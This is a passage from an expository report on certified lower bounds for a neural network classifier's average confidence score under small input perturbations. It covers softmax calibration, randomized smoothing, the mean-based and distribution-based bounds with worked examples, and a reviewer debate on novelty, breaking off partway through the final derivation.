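# Certified lower bounds on a neural network's average confidence score under input perturbation

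## What a confidence score is and why it is used as a measure of uncertainty

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one label from a fixed list of classes, along with a confidence score. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that users commonly read as the probability that the label is right. A small change to the input, sometimes too slight for a person to see, can change the score or the label. A certified lower bound on confidence addresses part of this problem. It is a mathematical guarantee that the score, averaged over many noisy copies of the input, will not fall below a given value for any change to the input up to a stated size. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proposed such bounds for image classifiers in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* and tested them on two standard collections of photographs.

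A floor under a number is only as useful as the number itself, so the score needs a close look before the guarantee does.

### From logits to a score

The final layer of the network computes one real number for each class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax formula turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into scores:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The scores are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a network that distinguishes cats, foxes and dogs computes the logits 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 for a photograph. The exponentials are 20.09, 4.48 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum, 26.22, gives scores of 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The label is "cat" and the confidence score is 0.77. Papers often call this top value the maximum softmax probability. Below, f is the trained classifier, or base network, and f_k(x) is the score it gives class k on input x.

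The score depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change it. The exponential is steep, so raising the cat logit from 3.0 to 4.0 increases the score from 0.77 to 0.90, and at 6.0 the score is above 0.98.

The formula doesn't take into account how often labels with such logits have turned out to be right, so any link between a score of 0.77 and a 77% chance of being correct has to come from training. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, encourages this link. It is the negative logarithm of the score on the correct class, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that its expected value is lowest only when the scores equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input. This ideal minimum is defined over the whole population of inputs, but a real network learns from a finite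 sample, so one has to check on fresh data how close it came.

### Ranking errors and deferring doubtful cases

Practitioners use the score partly because the network already computes it when choosing a label, so they don't need a second model or retraining. The score also helps identify which predictions are likely to be wrong.

The historical reference point is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which measured how well the top score separates a network's correct predictions from its wrong ones. The networks were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and the scores were compared on test images. The main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen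 wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The method also worked on text, with an AUROC of 82% for a film review classifier and 96% for a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper articles.

In the same experiments, wrong predictions had an average score of 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and Gimpel took this as a sign that the score is misleading when read as a probability, but these averages don't establish this on their own. If a classifier gives every input a score of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten, its scores are exactly right as probabilities, yet all its errors have a score of 0.9. High scores on errors show that individual predictions can be confident and wrong. Checking whether the scores match the true frequencies requires a separate measurement.

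A decade later, the top softmax score is still the standard baseline for predicting errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that no rival score computed from the same logits consistently beats it. They also show that because the score is a single number, it responds to small changes along only one direction in the network's feature space. In a common vision transformer with 768 feature dimensions, it is insensitive to small changes along the other 767. They added a second signal, the distance between an image's features and those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. The combination matched or improved the plain score's ranking in 382 of 385 test conditions with shifted data, though the gain was small wherever the plain score already ranked well.

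Ranking makes a threshold useful. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the oldest such rule, softmax response, in which the system outputs the label if the top score is at least some value τ and otherwise abstains. Abstaining usually means passing the case to a person, and Kumar and colleagues name disease diagnosis and credit scoring as settings where a human expert could take over when confidence is low. The share of cases the system keeps is its coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a perfect ordering that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. With that ordering, a network that is right on 80% of all inputs would have 100% accuracy on the cases it keeps at any coverage up to 80%, and about 89% (0.8/0.9) at 90% coverage. Real networks fall short of this, partly because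 their scores rank some errors above correct answers and partly because some inputs have no certain label.

A threshold also depends on the data used to choose it. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports on a classifier of eye photographs whose developers chose the threshold on validation images, aiming for 95% accuracy on the accepted cases. On test images from the same source, accuracy was 94.7% at a coverage of 0.88. On two outside collections, accuracy was 85.0% at a coverage of 0.67 and 66.5% at a coverage of 0.59. The scores dropped on these less familiar images, so the rule sent more of them to a person, but they did not drop nearly enough to keep accuracy on the accepted cases at 95%.

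### Calibration and two ways to measure it

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy: of all predictions made with a score of 0.8, 80% are right. In symbols, for every value p,

P(label correct | score = p) = p

This is calibration of the top class, the sense that matters for most of this report. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from full calibration, which is stricter because it requires the whole vector of scores to match the frequencies of all classes.

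The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into M bins by their score, takes the gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean score in bin m|

Suppose a network makes ten predictions. Five have a score of 0.9, and all five are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two are right. With ten bins of width 0.1, the two groups fall into different bins. The gap between accuracy and average score is |1.0 − 0.9| = 0.1 for the first group and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2 for the second. Each group contains half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

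With two bins of width 0.5 instead, all ten predictions fall in the upper bin, where the mean score is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE drops to 0.05. The network hasn't changed, but underconfidence in one group now cancels overconfidence in the other. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) gives this tendency of binning to understate miscalibration as its reason for also reporting the Brier score.

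The Brier score, for which lower is better, needs no bins. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses its top-label form, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. (The original version sums the squared differences over all classes.) In the example, each correct prediction at 0.9 contributes 0.01, each correct one at 0.6 contributes 0.16 and each wrong one at 0.6 contributes 0.36. The total is 0.05 + 0.32 + 1.08 = 1.45, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.145.

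That figure has two components. The calibration component is the average squared gap between score and accuracy, here 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025. The remaining 0.12 is refinement error, which measures how poorly the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It would remain even if each score were replaced by the true accuracy of its group. The distinction matters because calibration alone is easy to achieve. Giving all ten predictions a score of 0.7, the overall accuracy, would produce an ECE of zero, but the scores could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

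| Scores on the same ten predictions | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score (top label) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.145 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 for the first five, 0.4 for the rest | 0 | 0.12 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score can distinguish the last two rows, so Berta and colleagues prefer it for comparing recalibration methods. Rescaling a trained network's scores cannot reduce refinement error, so any fall in the Brier score after rescaling must come from better calibration.

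### How well calibrated real networks are

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer residual network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, while LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.049. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a 152-layer network had an ECE of 0.055. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by raising the network's confidence scores, and does so. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data rose.

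They also found a correction, temperature scaling, that takes little computation. It divides all logits by a single positive number T, chosen on held-out data, before applying softmax. The cat photograph's score of 0.77 becomes 0.57 with T = 2 and 0.95 with T = 0.5. The label never changes, because the largest logit stays the largest. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 0.165 to 0.013 and that of the ImageNet network from 0.055 to 0.019.

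Neural networks are no longer generally overconfident, at least on images like those they are trained on. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, credit *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) with finding that the newer designs of the time, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors. They report that this trend has since reversed. Among the six networks they compared on ImageNet, ConvNeXt, one of the three newer ones, had higher accuracy than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but also a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). The newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

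Hekler and colleagues also tested the six networks on 95 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet and on two sets of newly collected photographs. As the corruption increased, the newer networks became less accurate but their ECE improved. This is probably because the networks had been underconfident, so the drop in accuracy brought it closer to their confidence scores. The improvement is not evidence that they became better at recognizing their own limits. Recalibrating on clean images could also worsen calibration on corrupted ones. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the heaviest level of corruption. The ImageNet pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

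*CalArena* is the broadest recent comparison, with nearly 2,000 pairs of model and dataset, though only about 40 of them involve images. Berta and colleagues used the Brier score to compare raw confidence scores with dozens of recalibration methods. On both of the main image benchmarks, the raw scores beat fewer than 20% of the methods. On binary classification of tabular data with classical models, they beat about half, so recalibration hardly helped there. These win rates don't measure how large the improvements were. Still, together with the ImageNet results, they make it hard to defend reading an image classifier's raw score as a probability.

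Recalibrating the scores does little to improve deferral. Rabanser and Papernot find that rescaling methods such as temperature scaling rarely change the order of the scores. After recalibration, a score of 0.95 may correspond to 95% accuracy, but the system still accepts nearly the same errors as before if it accepts the same fraction of inputs.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Uncertainty about a label can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If six out of ten readers take a scrawled digit for a 4 and the other four take it for a 9, more training data will not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, a digit may be clear to anyone who has seen that style of handwriting, but the network's training set did not include it. More data would remove this kind of uncertainty.

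Standard calibration tests obscure this distinction because, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out, they assume that each input has one correct label. The paper instead recalibrates scores to match the spread of annotators' answers. A score of 0.6 for the scrawled digit would then correctly reflect the annotators' disagreement, not the model's ignorance.

Kumar and colleagues claim that the confidence score conveys epistemic uncertainty, which they attribute to a lack of useful features or of representative training data. (A lack of useful features in the input itself would normally count as noise.) They say a classifier can fail because of this uncertainty as well as because of an attack. Earlier certificates guarantee only that the label stays the same under small changes, so they don't account for epistemic uncertainty; certified confidence is meant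 to. As evidence, Kumar and colleagues plotted the softmax score against the size of the label guarantee for a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network, and found very little correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and weak guarantees, and many ImageNet images had low scores and strong guarantees.

The plots show that the score contains information that a label guarantee lacks, but not what that information is about. The experiment did not vary the amount of training data or compare ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones, and it would have needed at least one of these tests to separate missing knowledge from other sources of uncertainty.

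There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the claim. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the scores equal the true class probabilities. A network that reached this minimum would have no missing knowledge, but its score on the scrawled digit would still be 0.6. Training therefore pushes the score toward a measure of noise. Missing knowledge makes the score a less accurate estimate of the true probability, and the error can go in either direction, so the score on unfamiliar inputs is sometimes low and sometimes very high.

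Suppose five networks, trained from different random starting points, are shown two handwritten digits, one a scrawl and the other clear but in an unfamiliar hand. All five give the class "4" a score of 0.6 on the scrawl. On the clear digit, they give it 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20. The average is 0.6 both times, but the networks disagree about the clear digit, and such disagreement is a common indicator of epistemic uncertainty. Someone who has only the third network sees 0.6 for both digits and cannot tell the two cases apart.

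The ranking experiments give good support to the more modest claim that the score is informative about the risk of error from any source. That does not make the score a probability, and Kumar and colleagues concede near the end of their paper that their method does not guarantee the calibration of the underlying network and that the score may not reflect the chance that the prediction is correct. A certificate based on the score guarantees something about the network's output, but calibration must be measured separately to establish how the certificate relates to whether the predicted label is correct.

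### Guarantees for every input in a ball

The guarantee concerns adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that someone chooses deliberately to spoil the network's output. The target is usually the label, though an attacker can also push the score up or down while the label stays put. To say how small a change is, one needs a measure of length, and the bounds in question use the Euclidean or ℓ2 length: square the change in each coordinate, add up the squares and take the root. The ℓ2 ball of radius R around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with

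‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ R

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, which makes 3,072 coordinates. If the values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.5, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 each, roughly two steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. The ball also contains every other change with the same Euclidean length.

No test can try every perturbed input in the ball around an original input. Even if the best available attack finds nothing, a stronger one may succeed later, and Kumar and colleagues note that this has often happened to defenses without proofs. A certificate covers the entire ball. For example, it can guarantee that the score for "cat" is at least 0.6 at every input within a distance of 0.5 from a given photograph. Emde and colleagues express the general form as a lower and an upper limit that hold for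 all perturbations up to the radius.

A lower bound on the confidence score under perturbation is hard to prove for an unmodified deep network, because the score can change steeply between neighboring inputs. Some methods derive bounds from the network's structure, but according to Kumar and colleagues, the complexity of current networks has limited their use on datasets as large as ImageNet. Averaging the score over random noise makes it change more gradually, and one can calculate a limit on how fast the average changes without knowing the network's internal structure.

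## Averaging over noisy copies of the input: votes, mean scores and the mean-based bound

Gaussian smoothing replaces a network's answer on an input x with its average answer on many noisy copies of x. To make each copy, one adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. The technique is also called randomized smoothing, a name that comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

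The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 coordinates and σ = 0.25, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 14, while the certificates below cover changes of length 1 or less. If an attacker moves the photograph by 0.25, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by one standard deviation in a single direction. The old and new distributions still overlap heavily, so an average over one cannot differ much from an average over the other.

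A network trained only on clean images classifies such noisy copies badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with the same noise added. A larger σ can extend the guarantee to a larger radius, but it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images without any attack, and for 49% the correct label was guaranteed within a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, the correct label was guaranteed within a radius of 3 for 12% of the images, but accuracy without any attack fell to 44%.

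### Votes and mean scores

There are two natural things to average. Write η for the random noise; f_k is again the base network's score for class k. The vote share of class k is the probability that k is the network's top class on a noisy copy:

p_k(x) = P(top class of f at x + η is k)

The smoothed score is the expected confidence score of class k on a noisy copy:

f̄_k(x) = E[f_k(x + η)]

The majority vote and the smoothed score can lead to different labels. Suppose a network distinguishes only cats and foxes. It gives "cat" a score of 0.55 on 60% of the noisy copies of a photograph and 0.10 on the other 40%. The vote share of "cat" is 0.60, so the majority vote is "cat". The smoothed score of "cat" is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37, so "fox" has the higher smoothed score.

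Despite this difference, one proof covers both. The vote share of class k is the mean, over noisy copies, of a function v_k that equals 1 where the network's top class is k and 0 elsewhere, just as the smoothed score is the mean of f_k. The proof requires only that the function take values between 0 and 1, which both v_k and f_k do. *Lecture 14* (2019), a set of course notes on certified defenses, likewise treats a classifier that outputs only labels as one that puts probability 1 on its chosen class. It adds that converting scores to labels loses information.

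Either way, the guarantee applies to the average, not to the score from a single run of the base network on the clean photograph.

### The worst function with a given mean

Let g be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let e be its mean over noisy copies of x. An attacker moves the input from x to x′, a distance d away. If e is all we know about g, how low can its mean over noisy copies of x′ be?

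The first step is to compare how often each point occurs in the two clouds. For a point z, let t be its position along the line from x toward x′, with t = 0 at x and t = d at x′. The density of the new cloud at z, divided by the density of the old one, is

exp((t·d − d²/2) / σ²)

This ratio depends only on t and grows with t. After the move, points on the side of x away from x′ become rarer, and points on the side toward x′ become more common.

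The mean of g over the old cloud must be e, and g can be at most 1 at any point. Its mean over the new cloud is lowest when the score is concentrated where the ratio is smallest, which is at the points with the lowest t. The minimum is therefore reached by a function h that equals 1 on the low-t side of a plane perpendicular to the attack and 0 on the other side. The plane is positioned so that the mean of h over the old cloud is e.

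To see that no other function does worse, let S be the side of the plane where h equals 1, and let c be the density ratio on the plane itself. A different function g with the same mean e has less score than h inside S and more outside it, by equal amounts in the old cloud. Moving to the new cloud multiplies the score missing inside S by at most c and the extra score outside S by at least c. The gain is therefore at least as large as the loss, so the mean of g in the new cloud is at least that of h.

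This is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. Cohen and colleagues used a similar argument for votes, and Kumar and colleagues proved the version for scores in their appendix.

The last step is to compute the mean of h in the new cloud. Φ stands for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 is the probability that a standard normal number is below 1, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the old cloud, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the budget runs out at t = σΦ⁻¹(e). In the new cloud, t has mean d and the same standard deviation. The probability of falling below the plane is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − d/σ), which gets smaller as d grows, so the worst case within a radius R is at distance R. For every x′ in the ball of radius R around x,

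mean of g at x′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ)

This becomes the mean-based bound when the smoothed score replaces the mean of g. A symmetric argument gives an upper bound of Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + R/σ).

If a photograph has a smoothed score of 0.8 for "cat", with σ = 0.25 and R = 0.25, the lower bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − 1) ≈ Φ(0.84 − 1) ≈ 0.44. The upper bound is about 0.97, so the smoothed score stays between about 0.44 and 0.97 under every change of length 0.25 or less. The table shows how the lower bound depends on the starting score and on r = R/σ.

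| Smoothed score at x | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

High scores are much better protected. At r = 1, a score of 0.99 loses at most 0.08, while a score of 0.80 may lose up to 0.36.

No better bound is possible from the mean alone, because h has mean e at x and its mean falls exactly to the bound. For a real network, the bound may be far too low. The worst case is a network that gives "cat" a score of 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. If most of the scores on noisy copies lie near 0.8, the network cannot be that function, and the distribution-based bound uses this information.

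The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula because only the direction of the attack matters. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognizable under stronger noise, so one can raise σ, and with it the radius, as resolution increases. This can help offset the fact that a fixed radius is a smaller change per pixel in a larger image.

The bound depends on the range of the scores. Kumar and colleagues state it for scores between any two limits a and b. One rescales the mean to p = (e − a)/(b − a), applies the bound to p and scales the result back. Suppose scores run from 0 to 2 with a mean of 1. At r = 1, the lower bound is 2 × Φ(−1) ≈ 0.32. With the same mean but an upper limit of 1,000, it would be only about 0.02, because the whole mean could come from a few very large scores in a thin region that the attacker moves away from. Without an upper limit,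 the bound drops to the bottom of the range. Many outputs, unlike softmax scores, have no fixed limits. Anomaly detectors' scores are typically unbounded, so *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) bounds a percentile of the noisy scores rather than their mean.

### The label radius

The same bound also gives a guarantee for the label. With two classes, the majority vote stays with class A as long as A's vote share is above one half. The bound guarantees this when Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ) > 1/2, which simplifies to R < σΦ⁻¹(p_A) because Φ(0) = 1/2. For σ = 0.25 and a vote share of 0.8, the label radius is 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21.

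With more classes, the vote share of A only has to stay above that of each rival. Let p_B be the vote share of the runner-up. After a change of length R, the share of A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ) and the share of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + R/σ). The first exceeds the second as long as

R < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This is the label radius of Cohen and colleagues. If the runner-up has a vote share of 0.15 in the same example, the radius is 0.125 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.23, slightly more than 0.21. In practice, Cohen and colleagues do not estimate the runner-up's share separately but assume all remaining votes go to one rival, which gives the two-class formula again.

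They also proved that this radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has exactly those vote shares at x and a different majority label at the changed input. One example is a classifier with a single flat boundary between two classes, for which the label radius equals the distance to the boundary.

The derivation does not require votes, so the same formula holds with smoothed scores in place of vote shares if one labels an input by its highest smoothed score. Kumar and colleagues use the simplest case, where a class's smoothed score is certain to stay above one half. The scores of all classes add up to 1, so that class is certain to remain the predicted class.

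### The same result as a limit on slope

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reached the same bound by asking how steeply the average can change at a single point. A function is L-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Their result, for σ = 1, is that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score is 1-Lipschitz. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) has the general version, in which the constant is 1/σ:

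|Φ⁻¹(mean at x′) − Φ⁻¹(mean at x)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖₂ / σ

Applying Φ to both sides gives the lower and upper bounds again. (*Lecture 14* has σ as the constant, which must be a slip, because more noise makes the average flatter.)

Salman and colleagues start their proof from Stein's lemma, which gives the slope of the smoothed function in a direction u as the mean of g(x + η) · (u·η), divided by σ². Among all functions with values in [0, 1] and mean e, this slope is largest for a function that equals 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, which is the same worst case as before. Its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(e))/σ, where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(e)) at e, and multiplying the two slopes gives 1/σ, the largest possible slope of Φ⁻¹ applied to the smoothed function.

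High scores are so well protected because the maximum slope given by the formula shrinks as the smoothed score approaches 1. It is 0.40/σ at a score of 0.5 and 0.027/σ, about one-fifteenth as much, at 0.99.

Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler limit on the smoothed score itself. When σ = 1, the score changes by at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 per unit of distance, whatever its value. For a score of 0.99 and r = 1, this guarantees only 0.19 (0.99 − 0.80), compared with 0.91 from the mean-based bound. They write that this limit and the mean-based bound give the same label radius when the top two classes are nearly tied. This is correct for two classes with scores near one half if the simpler limit uses the smallest valid constant, 0.40. With 0.80, its radius in near-ties is at most half that of the mean-based bound.

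Both forms of the result are still used. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to have a limited slope, derives the label radius from the Lipschitz statement and notes that it requires no assumptions about the base network's smoothness. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the mean-based bound to a score between 0 and 1 for feature encoders, which output a list of features instead of class scores.

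### Earlier work and a reviewer's objection

The idea of certifying averaged confidence scores is older than any of these proofs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, added noise inside the network or to its input, averaged the softmax scores and chose the class with the highest average. Their proof borrowed from differential privacy, a framework for randomizing computations on a database so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of outputs. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two numbers, ε and δ, describe how much the output distribution may change, and the resulting bound is

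smoothed score at x′ ≥ (smoothed score at x − δ) / exp(ε)

This bound is valid but loose. The standard formula for Gaussian noise in differential privacy is ε = r · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). At r = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, ε is 0.90, so a smoothed score of 0.8 is guaranteed to remain at least 0.7/2.46 = 0.28. Other choices of δ barely improve on this, whereas the mean-based bound gives 0.67. Cohen and colleagues also report that their label radius is much larger than that of Lecuyer and colleagues.

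Cohen and colleagues switched from mean scores to votes, and Salman and colleagues then went back to mean scores, but only for attacking and training the classifier. An attack can use a softmax score to find which direction to move the input, but not a vote, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a class boundary and is flat elsewhere. Salman and colleagues trained networks on the images these attacks produced, then certified the result with votes, as Cohen and colleagues had. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, the share of test images with a correct and certified label rose from 49% to 56%.

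One NeurIPS reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper objected that averaging scores was not new. The reviewer said that Salman and colleagues had already discussed it and that the mean-based bound was an immediate application of their Lipschitz result. In an update, the reviewer noted that this result covers only σ = 1, sketched the derivation for that case and cited *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* for other values of σ.

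Kumar and colleagues largely accepted the point. In the published paper, they credit Salman and colleagues with studying the averaged score, call the mean-based bound a straightforward extension of the work of Cohen and colleagues, and use it as the baseline for a new bound based on the whole distribution of scores. The appendix has their own proof for any σ, followed by the reviewer's shorter one for σ = 1. The earlier result's restriction to σ = 1 is a minor gap, since measuring all distances in units of σ removes it. The objection is therefore right about the mean-based bound, and the reviewer praised the distribution-based bound as the paper's interesting contribution.

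### A secure label and a confident one

Averaging scores is useful even when votes already give a good label certificate, because a vote with a score of 51% counts as much as a vote with a score of 99%. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which 95% of the noisy copies vote for the same one of two classes, but the network is barely sure of its answer each time. The label radius is large, yet a user should have little confidence in the label.

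The table illustrates this for three hypothetical photographs, with two classes and σ = 0.25. The last column is the distance within which the mean-based bound guarantees a smoothed score above one half.

| Scores for "cat" on noisy copies | Vote share | Label radius from votes | Smoothed score | Label radius from smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on 95%, 0.49 on 5% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
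| 0.99 on 95%, 0.01 on 5% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 on 60%, 0.45 on 40% | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

The first two photographs get the same share of votes but different smoothed scores. In the third, the network is very confident on the noisy copies it labels "cat" and nearly undecided on the others, so averaging scores certifies a radius three times as large as voting does. The radius in the first row is tiny partly because the mean-based bound has to allow for scores of 0 and 1, even though every actual score there is close to one half.

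The vote share sets some limits on the smoothed score. With two classes, a vote for "cat" needs a score of at least 0.5, so a vote share of 0.95 allows any smoothed score from about 0.48 to 0.98. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, a class can win a vote with a score just above 0.001 if all the others are slightly lower, so a very secure label can have a smoothed score close to zero.

The available evidence on how often real images combine a secure label with a low score is the pair of plots mentioned earlier, in which Kumar and colleagues saw very little correlation between label radius and softmax score. Cohen and colleagues had trained the two networks, a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) for ImageNet, with noise of σ = 0.25. Kumar and colleagues also showed photographs with small radii and high scores next to others with large radii and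 low scores, and saw no pronounced visual difference.

The reviewer who had questioned the novelty of averaging also disagreed with this reading, writing that the plot seemed to show a correlation. Another reviewer counted the experiment among the paper's strengths. The disagreement concerns the CIFAR-10 plot, since the version they reviewed had results only for that dataset. Kumar and colleagues report no correlation coefficient that could settle it. Two reviewers asked for ImageNet results.

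The ImageNet plot is also harder to interpret because many of its images sit at a ceiling on the label radius. The ceiling exists because a finite number of noisy copies can never prove that the vote share is exactly 1. With 100,000 copies, all voting for the same class, and a failure probability of 0.001, the provable vote share is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.25 × 3.81 = 0.95. The true radii of images at this ceiling may differ widely, but the plot cannot show any relation between those radii and the scores. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the larger number of classes lowers ImageNet scores, which would make low scores common even among images with secure labels.

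The argument for certifying confidence holds even if the correlation is moderate, because a user who sees only a large radius could not rule out a low score. The ImageNet plot contains many images with a large radius and a low score. The strength of the correlation affects how much the smoothed score adds on a typical image. Measuring that strength would require a rank correlation for each dataset, computed on images below the ceiling or with enough noisy copies to raise the ceiling.

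## Using the whole distribution of scores to sharpen the bound

The mean-based bound has to hold even for a network that gives "cat" a score of 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. But estimating the mean requires computing the scores of many noisy copies, and these scores may already rule out such a network. If nearly all of them lie between 0.7 and 0.9, the network cannot be this worst case. The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues uses this information to give the distribution-based bound. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of their paper reports some debate about whether the results follow easily from earlier theory, but a consensus that using the full distribution of scores was interesting and worth publishing.

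### Cutting the score into levels

Fix a class k, such as "cat", and a level s between 0 and 1. Let p_s(x) be the share of noisy copies of x on which the base network gives that class a score of at least s:

p_s(x) = P(f_k(x + η) ≥ s)

This share never increases as s rises. The shares p_s across all levels contain the same information as the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the scores, so several papers call the result the CDF bound.

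Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 0.9 on 80% of the noisy copies of a photograph and 0.4 on the other 20%. Every copy scores at least 0.4, so p_s = 1 for s up to 0.4. Only 80% of the copies score higher than that, so p_s = 0.8 for s above 0.4 and up to 0.9. No copy scores above 0.9, so p_s = 0 for any larger s.

The smoothed score is the area under the curve of p_s:

f̄_k(x) = ∫₀¹ p_s(x) ds

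This holds because a score of 0.9 reaches every level from 0 to 0.9, a range of length 0.9. Averaging these lengths over all copies gives the same result as adding up the shares over all levels. In the example, the area is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the ordinary mean is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

### The proof, one level at a time

For a given level s, let v_s be the function that equals 1 at inputs where the "cat" score is at least s and 0 elsewhere. It works like a vote, except that the question is whether the score reaches s instead of which class comes first. Its mean over noisy copies of x is p_s(x). The mean-based bound holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, so it holds for v_s. With r = R/σ, every x′ within distance R of x satisfies

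p_s(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_s(x)) − r)

When p_s(x) is exactly 1 or 0, the right-hand side is also 1 or 0.

The next step is to combine the levels. Choose levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n between 0 and 1, set s₀ = 0, and round every score down to the nearest level. Rounding down can only lower the smoothed score. The rounded scores at x′ have a mean of Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) · p_{s_j}(x′), and applying the inequality above to each term gives

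f̄_k(x′) ≥ Σ_{j=1}^{n} (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_{s_j}(x)) − r)

This is the lower bound in the theorem, written for scores between 0 and 1. As the levels move closer together, the sum approaches an integral:

f̄_k(x′) ≥ ∫₀¹ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_s(x)) − r) ds

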